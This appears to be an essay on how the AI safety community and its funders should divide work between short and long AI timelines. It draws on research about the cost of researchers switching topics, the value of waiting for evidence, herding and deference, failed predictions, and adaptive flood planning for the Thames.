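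Coefficient Giving's main argument for dividing its money among areas is now that some values have no common scale, and it accepts that its choices won't be the best by any single standard. That argument doesn't apply to time horizons, because two people who expect AI in 2028 and 2038 disagree about a fact and may want the same outcome. The case for dividing effort between early and late arrival therefore has to rest on diminishing returns and the ability to change course later, which Coefficient Giving also mentions. It adds that small donors can reasonably choose one area, because only a large funder has enough money to use up the best opportunities.

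The policy also doesn't protect long-horizon AI work from short-horizon AI work. Both are funded from the global catastrophic risk budget, so a funder could keep all four budgets intact and still spend all of that budget on projects for 2027.

Fixed budgets can waste money when opportunities vary from year to year. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows that fixed budgets lead a funder to value the same things differently in different years. Suppose an extra million dollars would do 2 units of good for global health and 6 for AI risk one year, and the reverse the next. If the funder lends a million from the global health budget to AI risk in the first year and returns it in the second, each cause loses 2 units in one year and gains 6 in the other. A funder that never moves money between budgets misses this gain.

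Sempere acknowledges that allowing trades would fix the problem, but he would prefer that the funder estimate the relative value of different causes directly. He also admits that such estimates are still very rough for work on the long-term future, and that he knew little about how the funder worked internally. Short AI timelines also make trades harder. If the managers of the global health budget lend money to AI risk in 2027 and AI transforms the world in 2028, they may never be repaid, or may be repaid when the money is no longer useful. They should therefore ask for more than a million in return, or lend less.

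Separate budgets inside one organisation also leave the decisions with one group of people. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares a dominant funder to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. It notes that AI safety has other funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so if one funder rejects a project because of its timeline, the applicants can try another. Expected donations from Anthropic employees could add to this variety, unless most of those donors defer to the same few advisers.

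## What does changing direction cost, and when is it worth paying?

In the logarithmic version of the allocation model, ten of 100 researchers had to change topics when the forecast probability of early arrival rose from 50% to 60%. Under the model's assumptions, they were just as good at their new work from the first day. Real researchers who change topics have to learn new methods, find new collaborators and leave projects unfinished. There is little direct evidence on how much AI safety researchers lose by switching, but there are good estimates for scientists in general.

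### How scientists fare when they change topic

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) covers 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. It gives each paper a "pivot size" by comparing the journals the paper cited with those its author had cited over the previous three years. The scale runs from 0, for the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, for no overlap. A paper counted as a hit if it was among the most cited 5% in its field and year.

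The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the worse their papers did. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer. When researchers moved into a new broad field, such as from physics to biology, their chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by about 40%. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots were eventually published, compared with two thirds of those with the largest.

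Part of this gap arises because people who pivot differ from those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the penalty shrank by nearly half. If the penalty for changing fields shrinks as much, a switch lowers a researcher's chance of a hit by about 22%. Researchers in their first three years also faced the penalty, so being early in a career offers little protection.

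A retraction, like a new forecast, can devalue a line of research that someone has spent years on. Hill and colleagues followed 18,505 researchers who had cited a paper at least twice before it was retracted, and compared them with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Afterwards, the researchers affected by the retraction moved further from their old topics than the comparison group did, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to that group. This is more than twice the loss we would expect from ordinary pivots that small. But the retraction may also have made their existing knowledge less useful, so the move itself may not have caused all of the loss.

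The closest parallel to a sudden change in AI timelines is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In each of 130 fields, at least 20 authors published a paper on the disease in 2020. For some, the new topic was close to their earlier work. A researcher who had studied bat viruses and a related coronavirus had a pivot size of 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus. Another, who had modelled urban crime, had a pivot size of 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the disease's spread.

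The 2020 papers were too recent for citation counts, so Hill and colleagues judged them by the journals that accepted them, and found the penalty again. COVID-19 teams were 28% larger than was normal for their fields and included unusually many new collaborators. Larger teams and new collaborators were both associated with better results, but neither removed the penalty. It appeared in 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 90% for other papers that year. In an emergency, then, researchers whose existing work is closest to the urgent problem should move first.

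The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed this research before *Nature* published it, objected that the research had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. Hill and colleagues did find the penalty when they used 154 research fields. The objection about benefits is harder to answer, because citations measure attention from other scientists, and a paper on an urgent problem can be worth writing even if it is less likely to be a hit.

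### What it takes to make scientists move

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, sometimes holds grant competitions that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers looked at which of roughly 140,000 scientists applied to each competition and how close its topic was to their earlier publications. From their choices he worked out how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

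Moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, a small change of direction, required about four times as much funding. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) put the cost of a 30% change in a scientist's work at about $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Scientists who won the money moved towards the NIH's topics, but the effect faded after four to five years.

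Money had much less effect on scientists' decisions to apply for targeted grants than how close their work already was to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. A funder who wants quick results on a new topic should therefore look for the few people who are nearly working on it already. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

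### Do these costs apply to AI safety?

Researchers probably lose less by changing direction in AI safety than in medicine. A biomedical scientist may need a new piece of equipment costing more than $100,000, whereas someone who moves from interpretability to AI control can keep using the same models, code and rented computing power. AI safety is also a young field, so its researchers have less specialised knowledge to leave behind. Its projects are short too, so a researcher whose first two papers on a new topic are weak may get through them in one year instead of five.

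Some of the few exceptions to the pivot penalty are in computer science, such as distributed computing and computer hardware, where papers with larger pivots did slightly better. But that may be an artifact of the method, because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, which makes researchers seem to change topic more often than they do. The larger fields of computer science showed the usual penalty. The data also end in 2020, before researchers had AI assistants that could explain an unfamiliar field's literature or write code for it.

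Myers's prices are even harder to apply to AI risk research, because they measure how much money it took to attract scientists who could instead apply for NIH funding on their own topics. Someone who works on AI risk because she thinks it is urgent may switch topics without extra money, but her community still loses the work she would have produced while she was learning the new one.

The size of the move matters more than the field. Jurkovic advises outside technical researchers to measure AI progress, which for many of them would mean running different experiments with skills they already have. MIRI's change from mathematics to advertising was much larger. In policy work, an adviser who changes subject also has to earn the trust of new officials, a difficulty that neither study measured.

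Even a modest loss of productivity from changing topics can greatly reduce how many people should move. In the allocation model, the new forecast at first made work on early arrival 1.5 times as valuable as work on late arrival. If people who move become 22% less productive, only about four of the 100 should move, instead of ten. If they become 40% less productive, nobody should, because each person's work would be worth only 0.9 times as much as before (1.5 × 0.6). These figures assume that the loss is permanent. If people recover quickly, somewhat more of them should move.

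Changing the balance through newcomers disrupts less work than moving established researchers, because newcomers have no projects to leave. At the field's recent growth rate, a community of 100 gains about 21 people in a year. If all of them prepared for early arrival, an even split would become 71 to 50, or 59% on early arrival, without anyone changing topic. But new people need training, so this works badly if the deadline is only a year away.

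### How long a switch takes to pay off

Suppose a researcher loses six months of output when she switches, and then produces 30% more per year than before. With T years left, she produces 1.3 × (T − 0.5) years' worth of her current output by switching and T by staying, so switching increases her total output only if she has more than about 2.2 years left. If she has only one year left, she will spend half of it switching, so the new work must be more than twice as productive to be worthwhile.

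The table shows how productive the new work must be, compared with the old, for the researcher to break even.

| Time left | 1 month lost | 3 months lost | 6 months lost | 12 months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.09 | 1.33 | 2.00 | Never |
| 2 years | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 5 years | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

A shorter timeline therefore makes it more urgent to switch to faster work, but leaves less time to make up for the work lost in switching. Which effect is stronger depends on what the researcher would otherwise do. If she publishes useful results every few months, she loses six months of results by switching. But if she has just begun a six-year programme and expects AI in one year, the programme would produce nothing in time anyway. Unless future AI systems can build on her unfinished work, she loses nothing by switching, and even a modest result in the second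 half of the year would be a gain.

When timelines become very short, researchers should change direction mainly if they can't finish their current projects in time. Someone who would only be 30% more productive elsewhere should stay. Someone two months from finishing a useful project should usually finish it first, because leaving now would save two months but lose the whole result.

The researcher doesn't know exactly how long she has. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the new work needs to be only 1.41 times as productive to make up for six lost months, instead of twice as productive. There is a 71% chance that AI won't arrive during those six months, and if it doesn't, she can expect as much time ahead as when she began. However, much of the benefit comes from cases in which AI arrives later than expected. If the new work is better only when AI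 arrives early, she shouldn't count the extra years in those cases.

### When to wait for more evidence

A researcher who followed Jurkovic's forecast changes would have switched to slower work in February 2026 and back in November. She would have spent six of those nine months learning a job she was about to leave, and then lost another six after switching back.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) present an economic theory of decisions like this, for firms considering investments they can't easily undo. If a firm waits, it may learn something that saves it from a bad investment, so the option to invest later has value. The firm gives up that option by investing now, so it should invest only if the expected return exceeds the direct cost by at least the option's value.

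The same logic applies to a researcher who is 60% confident that a new forecast will hold up. If it does, the new work is worth 50% more than her present work, and if it doesn't, the two are equally good. Switching would lose her six months of output. If she waits three months for evidence that will settle the matter, she has a 60% chance of missing three months of the extra benefit, an average loss of 0.9 months of output. She also has a 40% chance of avoiding a pointless switch, which saves her 2.4 months on average, so she should wait. If she were 90% confident, waiting would lose her 1.35 months and save only 0.6, so she should switch at once.

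A researcher can also wait too long to switch. If she has 30 months left and would be 30% more productive after a six-month switch, switching is worthwhile now but won't be in four months, when she has only 26 left. Evidence that arrives in month five would therefore come too late to act on.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a proposed canal through Everglades National Park. If the government postpones the canal, it can still build it later, but it can't restore the park after building, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. McDonald and Siegel calculated how large that margin should be and found that, under some ordinary assumptions, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

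Their model also covers opportunities that might suddenly become worthless, as when a rival brings out a better product. In the simplest case, the benefit has no upward or downward trend, and the investor should act when the ratio of benefits to costs reaches b / (b − 1). Here b is the solution greater than 1 to ½σ²b(b − 1) = r + λ, where σ measures how much the benefit fluctuates each year, r is the interest rate, and λ is the rate at which such opportunities become worthless.

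Treating AI's arrival as the event that makes a switch worthless gives the following thresholds, with an interest rate of 2%.

| Yearly chance that AI arrives | Threshold if the benefit fluctuates by about 14% a year | Threshold if it fluctuates by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

If AI may arrive soon, a researcher loses most of her reason to wait for better information, because the opportunity to switch may be gone before she gets it. But when forecasts are unstable, she should require the benefit of switching to exceed the cost by a larger margin. If the benefit fluctuates by 50% a year, it should be at least one and a half times the cost before she switches, even if AI has an even chance of arriving within the year. A shorter timeline lowers this threshold but also makes it harder to reach, because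 her estimate of the benefit has to allow for the chance that AI arrives soon after she switches.

These thresholds are too high for most researchers, because in the model a move is permanent. A researcher can usually return to her old topic with some loss, so a smaller margin is enough to justify moving. The thresholds fit better for moves that are hard to reverse, such as resigning from an AI company or closing a research group.

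People can also make their moves easier to reverse, for example by taking leave from a degree, as Levin did, instead of dropping out. A researcher can join one project in a new area before committing to the area, so that she loses less time if she later moves completely. Funders could pay for the months of retraining. Myers knew of no major scientific funding agency that offered a grant just to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories.

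### Is it easier to lengthen a plan than to shorten one?

The break-even calculation supports Delaney's view that a plan for early arrival is easier to correct than a plan for late arrival. A researcher who loses six months by switching needs a gain of only 5% to break even if she has ten years left, but 100% if she has one. Forethought adds that people who do direct work for early arrival also build a research community that could later turn to other problems.

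The claim is weaker for work that has to happen in stages. Suppose AI will arrive at the end of 2036, and everyone prepares for early arrival until they realise this. A researcher who needs six months to switch and six years to complete a programme must change her plans by the middle of 2030. She has until the middle of 2031 if she switches to a book that takes five years to have an effect. Founding a new field takes about ten years, so it is already too late for anyone who needs six months to switch.

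Someone who plans for early arrival may also never see a clear reason to start the slow work. If AI has a constant 30% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date stays about two years away, so she could sensibly put off a six-year programme every year. But there is a 12% chance that AI won't arrive within six years, in which case she could have finished the programme by starting it at the beginning.

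For one researcher, this is not a mistake, since the programme had an 88% chance of being too late. A community of hundreds can still have a few people start it, as long as the programme would be at least eight times as valuable as the quick work they would otherwise do. These should be people who already know the subject, because they can start without losing six months. If they all leave for faster work and new people have to restart the subject, a later change of plan will take much more than six months.

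## Why do communities stick to one time horizon, or all move at once?

In the allocation model, only about ten of 100 researchers should move when the forecast probability of early arrival rises from 50% to 60%. Moving too many can do far more harm than moving nobody, and real communities can easily make either mistake.

Most of the research on why groups make these mistakes is about people outside AI safety, such as business students, cancer biologists and members of small religious movements. The main direct evidence from AI safety is a survey of whom people trust about timelines. The other explanations are plausible for AI safety, but nobody has shown how much they matter there.

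### Staying with a failing plan

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing plan because one chose it. The standard demonstration is a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) describe it and try to repeat it in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. Participants imagined being the chief financial officer of a struggling company and gave $10 million to one of its two product lines. They then saw five years of results. Half learned that their choice was still losing money while the other line had become profitable, and half learned the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two lines.

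Other participants saw the same results but were told that someone else had made the first choice. Staw found that people gave far more to a failing product line if they had picked it themselves. A manager can have good reasons to keep funding a weak product, but a newcomer should find those reasons just as persuasive.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues tested 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than Staw had. Their participants gave more to whichever line was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. But the new experiment didn't ask the people who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, as Staw's had. If people escalate to defend themselves, the written justification could be part of the cause.

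Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only the condition in which Staw's effect should be strongest and found no escalation. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one failure (the Polish experiment) and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reported "partial support" for Staw. Escalation probably happens in some circumstances, but it is less reliable than its fame suggests.

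People may also stay with a choice simply because they still prefer it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, suggest that Staw's result may come from preference rather than responsibility. Someone who chooses a product line usually likes it better than the alternative, and may still like it better after a few bad years.

This makes escalation hard to identify in AI safety. A researcher who began a ten-year programme in 2020 and continued after the METR report might be defending her earlier choice, or she might still think her subject matters most. A funder could check whether equally skilled people with no stake in the programme would start it today, which is roughly the comparison Staw made. Nobody seems to have done this systematically.

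The best-documented cases of keeping the same plans are also ambiguous. Jurkovic kept his recommendations when his forecast moved later by two years, and 80,000 Hours kept its focus on AI through the pessimism of autumn 2025. In both cases the forecasts then moved earlier again, so changing plans would probably have been a mistake.

### Reputation, grants and senior people

Changing course can damage a person's reputation. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner's *Staying the course* found that observers trusted people who had escalated their commitment more than people who had backed out. Those who had escalated also made more trustworthy choices later, returning 15% more money. According to Georgetown University, business leaders told one of the researchers that abandoning a commitment did political damage that economic models left out.

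An organisation may stick with an outdated plan because it has correctly judged that its staff, donors and readers would trust it less if it changed. But Dorison and colleagues found that people escalated their commitment just as often in private as in public. They suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that they follow them even when nobody is watching.

Grants can also keep researchers on one time horizon. Suppose the 50 researchers preparing for late arrival all have three-year grants. If the end dates are evenly spread, about 17 grants will end within a year, so ten people can move without breaking a grant commitment. But if one wave of donations paid for all 50 grants in the same month, the first could be two years or more from ending.

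The donations expected from Anthropic's staff in 2027 could commit the field to short timelines, which may still be widespread then. If the donations pay for many new jobs that make sense only if AI arrives very early, the field could find it hard to adjust if AI arrives later. Short grants would reduce this risk but make it harder to hire people for long projects.

A field's leaders can also slow it down, even unintentionally. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leaders lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published about 8% more on average. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

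Few of these leaders had been able to control grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure on that person's own subject.

AI safety is too young for a similar study, and its leaders sometimes change direction themselves. MIRI's leaders gave up the research programme they were best known for while they were still in charge. But the field is small, with a few prominent thinkers and one very large funder, so newcomers could easily be reluctant to work on a time horizon that those people dismiss. If so, some projects would never be proposed, and a funder who looked only at its applications wouldn't notice they were missing.

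### Timelines as a badge

In his Forethought essay, Ord complains that people treat timelines as a contest between camps, picking a side, identifying with it, and gloating when new evidence supports it. Someone whose friends and colleagues all belong to one camp could then feel disloyal for changing their forecast.

The best-known forecasters don't seem to have behaved like this. Ord's examples of people with long timelines include Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Ord compares Erdil's and Kokotajlo's 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. By March 2026, Kokotajlo had moved later and Erdil had moved earlier, which brought their forecasts closer together. Kokotajlo has since moved earlier again in response to new evidence. These forecasters' followers may be more stubborn, but there are no comparable records of their views.

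Dividing into camps can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Those who worry about AI risk often stress that the world could change within a few years, while more conservative commentators stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord believes both, and two people who share his forecast could end up in opposite camps because one talks about the dangerous possibility and the other about the likely one.

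Publishing a forecast can also make the forecaster less willing to change it. A forecaster who posted revised dates on LessWrong in 2025 worried about becoming anchored to them. The forecaster thought that the estimates of anyone updating properly should move around a bit, and that their past views should look somewhat confused in retrospect. Readers who treat every revision as an embarrassment make it harder to update this way.

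### Why a whole field can change direction

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura described how laboratories that had studied cancer in many different ways quickly turned to molecular genetics during the 1980s. She attributed this to the arrival of a theory and a set of methods that worked well together. According to the theory, many cancers begin when certain normal genes change, so specialists in different subjects now shared a question. The methods, which let scientists copy and alter DNA, had become standard enough for a laboratory to buy the materials and train newcomers quickly.

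Scientists could therefore find problems they could solve with the staff and money they had. Each laboratory that joined also made it easier for the next one to find trained staff, colleagues and funding.

Diminishing returns stop the movement at ten people in the allocation model, but in Fujimura's account each person who moves makes moving easier and more rewarding for the next. Scientists can therefore keep moving, each for sensible reasons, long after one more person would be more valuable in the old work.

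Parts of AI safety have similar advantages. A researcher who wants to test current models can rent them, use published benchmarks and expect a paper within months. Agent foundations has far fewer ready-made tools. People may drift towards fast experimental work because it is easier to do and to fund, and then cite short timelines as the reason. If they stayed there when timelines got longer, that would be evidence of this. This is a guess based on the cancer case, and the comparison is imperfect because Fujimura's scientists were responding to new methods, which a new forecast doesn't provide.

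### Cascades

People can also move together because they learn from each other's choices. Economists call the extreme case an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee published a theory of it in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch independently published one the same year.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to prepare for AI arriving early or late. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not why.

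1. The first researcher follows her own evidence.
2. The second also follows his own. If it conflicts with her choice, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and we assume that he trusts his own.
3. If both chose early arrival, the third can infer that two pieces of evidence favour it. She should choose early arrival even if her own evidence points the other way, because it is outweighed by two to one.
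4. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, since she would have made it anyway. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

The first two researchers have a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong. If they disagree, the third starts again from her own evidence. So one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, no matter how many people join it. If 101 researchers had instead voted on their own evidence, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

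Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence and a little more can reverse them. A hundred people may have made the same choice, but only the first two choices revealed any evidence, and the combined evidence gives odds of 4 to 1 that AI will arrive early. Suppose a public report appears that is three times as likely if AI will arrive late. The odds fall to 4 to 3, and the next researcher whose own evidence points to late arrival should act on it.

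The swing from pessimism in autumn 2025 to alarm in 2026 looks somewhat like this, since Epoch's index rose at about the same pace throughout the pessimistic period. But nobody has shown that AI safety researchers choose their work by copying each other. Leading forecasters also publish long explanations of their reasoning, whereas people in the model see only others' choices.

The November updates weren't a clear case either. The forecasters were mostly reacting to the same report and would probably have moved even if they hadn't seen the others move. The closest match to the model is that readers could see METR's conclusions but, because of Anthropic's redactions, had to take some of its reasons on trust.

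### Whose timelines do people use?

In October 2022, Clarke suggested in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out themselves. Clarke suspected that they were treating each other's views as independent when all of them came from the same ten or so people, which would probably make them overconfident.

Clarke also helped to run a survey that month, in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on timelines. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own judgement, each named at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving more points to first choices changed the order slightly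 but not the overall picture.

Even these six were not fully independent. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report on biological anchors under Open Philanthropy because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. They also suspected that some people lower on the list were deferring to people near the top.

The popularity of "my own judgement" seems to count against Clarke's suspicion, but it may be inflated. People in this community like to say they have thought a question through, and the survey didn't define how much thought makes a view independent. One reader admitted that a view that felt personal came very largely from the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given.

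The survey was small, anyone could answer it, and it is now four years old. It supports the claim that many people in the community took their timelines from a few forecasters, but not that they changed jobs when those forecasters changed their minds.

Deferring is often reasonable, since someone with a week to spend on timelines is unlikely to do better than Cotra, who has worked on them for years. But it can lead people to count the same opinion several times and to act all at once. If 40 of the 100 researchers follow one forecaster and she raises her estimate of the chance of early arrival, all 40 have the same reason to move on the same day. People who reached their own conclusions would be more likely to move at different times, so the later ones could see that others had already filled the places.

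### When the named year passes

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous account of a failed prediction. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe her.

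No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced that the flood had been called off because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now sought it, and tried to win converts to reassure themselves that they had been right. The book's account became a standard example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

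Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that the book *When Prophecy Fails* is largely false, using the researchers' own notes, some newly unsealed, and magazines of the period. If Kelly is right, the book gives little reason to expect that a failed date would make the AI safety community campaign harder for the same belief.

- **Before the date:** the group was already recruiting. Its members wrote for magazines, planned a book and pressed visiting teenagers to believe. The psychologists wrote that none of more than fifty recipients seemed to have published the group's first announcement, but one magazine had printed it in September.
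- **On the night:** the observers weren't passive. Martin thought Riecken had a special spiritual status. He criticised her first attempt to explain the failure, left the house, and then returned saying his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message about the flood being called off.
- **Afterwards:** the group fell apart. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and none of them describes or defends the prediction.

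Kelly accepts that members kept believing the new message for at least a few days. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said that Kelly's focus on recruiting seemed narrow. Gulyas pointed out that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to their general beliefs about UFOs, and he doubted that the book's flaws seriously weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance. The two are partly judging different beliefs, since Kelly counts only the specific prophecy and its replacement.

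A failed date seems more likely to weaken a movement than to energise it, and studies of other groups mostly support Kelly on this. He cites research on a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its predicted apocalypse did not happen, and on a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed dates. More optimistic reviews may have suffered from survivorship bias, because groups that survive are easier to find and study.

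The comparison with AI forecasts is only partly fair. Martin predicted a specific day with certainty, whereas Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts by January 2029. If AI hasn't matched them by then, a forecaster who gave 5% will have done better, but will have assigned the outcome only 1.3 times the probability Kokotajlo did (95% against 72%). That would justify trusting Kokotajlo only slightly less.

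Some AI forecasts are stated with near certainty. In February 2025 Amodei wrote that AI systems resembling a country of highly intelligent people would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If that means 95%, he gave a 5% chance that they would not arrive by the end of 2030, while a rival who said 50% gave that outcome ten times the probability. If the systems had not arrived by then, that would be a good reason to trust his forecasts much less.

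A failed date would also be weaker evidence against AI safety researchers' other beliefs than it was against Martin's. Her prediction and her belief in friendly extraterrestrials came from the same messages, so the failure of one was strong evidence against the other. The argument that advanced AI would be dangerous doesn't depend on its arriving in 2027. If 2028 begins uneventfully and researchers keep worrying about AI, they won't necessarily be rationalising, but they would be if they also refused to change their dates or insisted that the predicted event had happened invisibly.

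### Should forecasters avoid naming a year?

Ord warns that when people give a single year and it passes without incident, the public may consider the whole community discredited. He expects some of this in 2027 because of the publicity for *AI 2027*. If AI takes until 2035, he thinks people who work on its risks could have lost much of their influence by then. He therefore advises them to be less willing to say things that would look foolish if AI arrives late.

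There is a little evidence that this has begun. For example, one reader commented that they trusted the AI Futures Project less after its December 2025 update. But a single comment is weak evidence, and faster progress since then has made the scenario look better.

The risk remains, though, because even the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues left a substantial chance that AI would not match top experts before 2028. A successful pause would increase that chance. The forecasters would then have helped to prevent what they warned about, but many people would think the warning had been a false alarm.

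The obvious objection to Ord's advice is that nobody can check a vague forecast. Todd could compare forecasts with events only because the forecasters had given numbers and dates. Ord praises Kokotajlo for publishing whole probability curves, and publishes his own. But Ord's 80% interval is so wide that almost any arrival date in this century would fit it. He also suggests that a policymaker could fairly sum up such a forecast by saying that the forecaster has no idea when AI will come. A minister who hears that may well do nothing, which Ord thinks would be irresponsible.

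Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by giving probabilities for several fixed dates, such as 28% by January 2029 and 63% by January 2033. Those figures are hard to turn into a promise about one year, and both can count for or against the forecaster later. But they make a worse headline than "AI 2027", a scenario that so many people read partly because its title had a year in it.

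## What procedures help a community revise its plans in time and in proportion?

Engineers who protect cities from flooding don't know how fast the sea will rise, and they may need decades to plan and build a new barrier. Many therefore write into their plans what would make them change course. People who work on AI risk could use the same method, though they would have to apply it much faster.

### Planning for an unknown sea level

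In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) describe a version of this method that they developed for the Dutch government's water problems. Planners first set a measurable target for success. They then list the actions that could meet it and estimate a "sell-by date" for each, after which that action will no longer meet the target. A rough date will do, such as "between 40 and 60 years from now". A pathway is a sequence of actions in which each takes over when the previous one reaches its sell-by date.

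The planners also choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which they will act. A trigger can lead them to protect the existing plan, correct it, take advantage of an opportunity, or start again because its assumptions have failed. Jurkovic's condition for lobbying Washington, a severe AI incident, is a trigger for taking advantage of an opportunity. Haasnoot and colleagues give a similar example from water planning, where the public is more likely to support expensive projects after a very dry year.

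Their test case was the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water. They estimated that current policy would work for about 30 years and that small improvements would add another ten. Raising the lake's level by about a metre in spring would work beyond 2100, but nobody would need to do it before 2080. They therefore recommended starting with more efficient water use, which people with quite different political outlooks could accept, and restricting building around the lake so that a later government could still raise the level.

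Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. Floods vary so much from year to year that a real change in the climate is hard to detect. Politicians sometimes prefer vague targets, but how long a policy lasts depends heavily on the target. If the Dutch accept a water shortage once in 10 years instead of once in 100, current policy may last 50 years instead of 30. It is also very hard to prove that a planning method works, because nobody can test two plans on the same country over the same period.

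Planners also have to start preparing the next action well before the current one stops working. Suppose a group can check 80 AI-written safety papers a month, and the number it receives doubles every six months. If it needs a year to build a better way of checking them, it must start when it receives 20 a month, two doublings before it reaches its limit. If the number doubles every three months, it must start at five a month, long before anyone feels overworked.

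### How the Thames reviews went

London has used a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. As the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains, the agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. The agency tracks sea level, the condition of the defences, wildlife habitat, and how many people and buildings need protection.

By the first full review, the sea had risen about as fast as the plan had projected. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that this was no reason to change the 2070 date for replacing the Thames Barrier, the row of steel gates that closes the river to high tides. But the Environment Agency was closing the barrier more often. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, making the barrier less reliable. Higher walls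 upstream would let the agency leave it open for more tides.

The table shows the main changes, which come from the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or upgrade the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the replacement or upgrade working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
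| Time needed to plan higher defences downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Options for the barrier's future | Two favourites | All still open |

Two of these changes came from better estimates of how long people need to plan and approve the work. Even with a perfect sea level forecast, the agency could have missed its deadlines if it had never reviewed its lead times. AI safety organisations spend much more effort on updating their AI timelines than on recording how long their own projects take.

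In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers London may need to replace the Thames Barrier between 2050 and 2060, according to a summary by Greenwich Wire (2026). The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives the cost as at least £20 billion. The 2023 plan allows 30 years between the decision and a working replacement. If the work takes the full 30 years, the decision was due between 2020 and 2030, and the official deadline of 2040 is too late.

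The hydrologist Hannah Cloke had already criticised the agency's "wait-and-see attitude". In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, she notes that Britain took 31 years to build the present barrier after the flood of 1953. The original plan allowed 20 years, which therefore looked short from the start.

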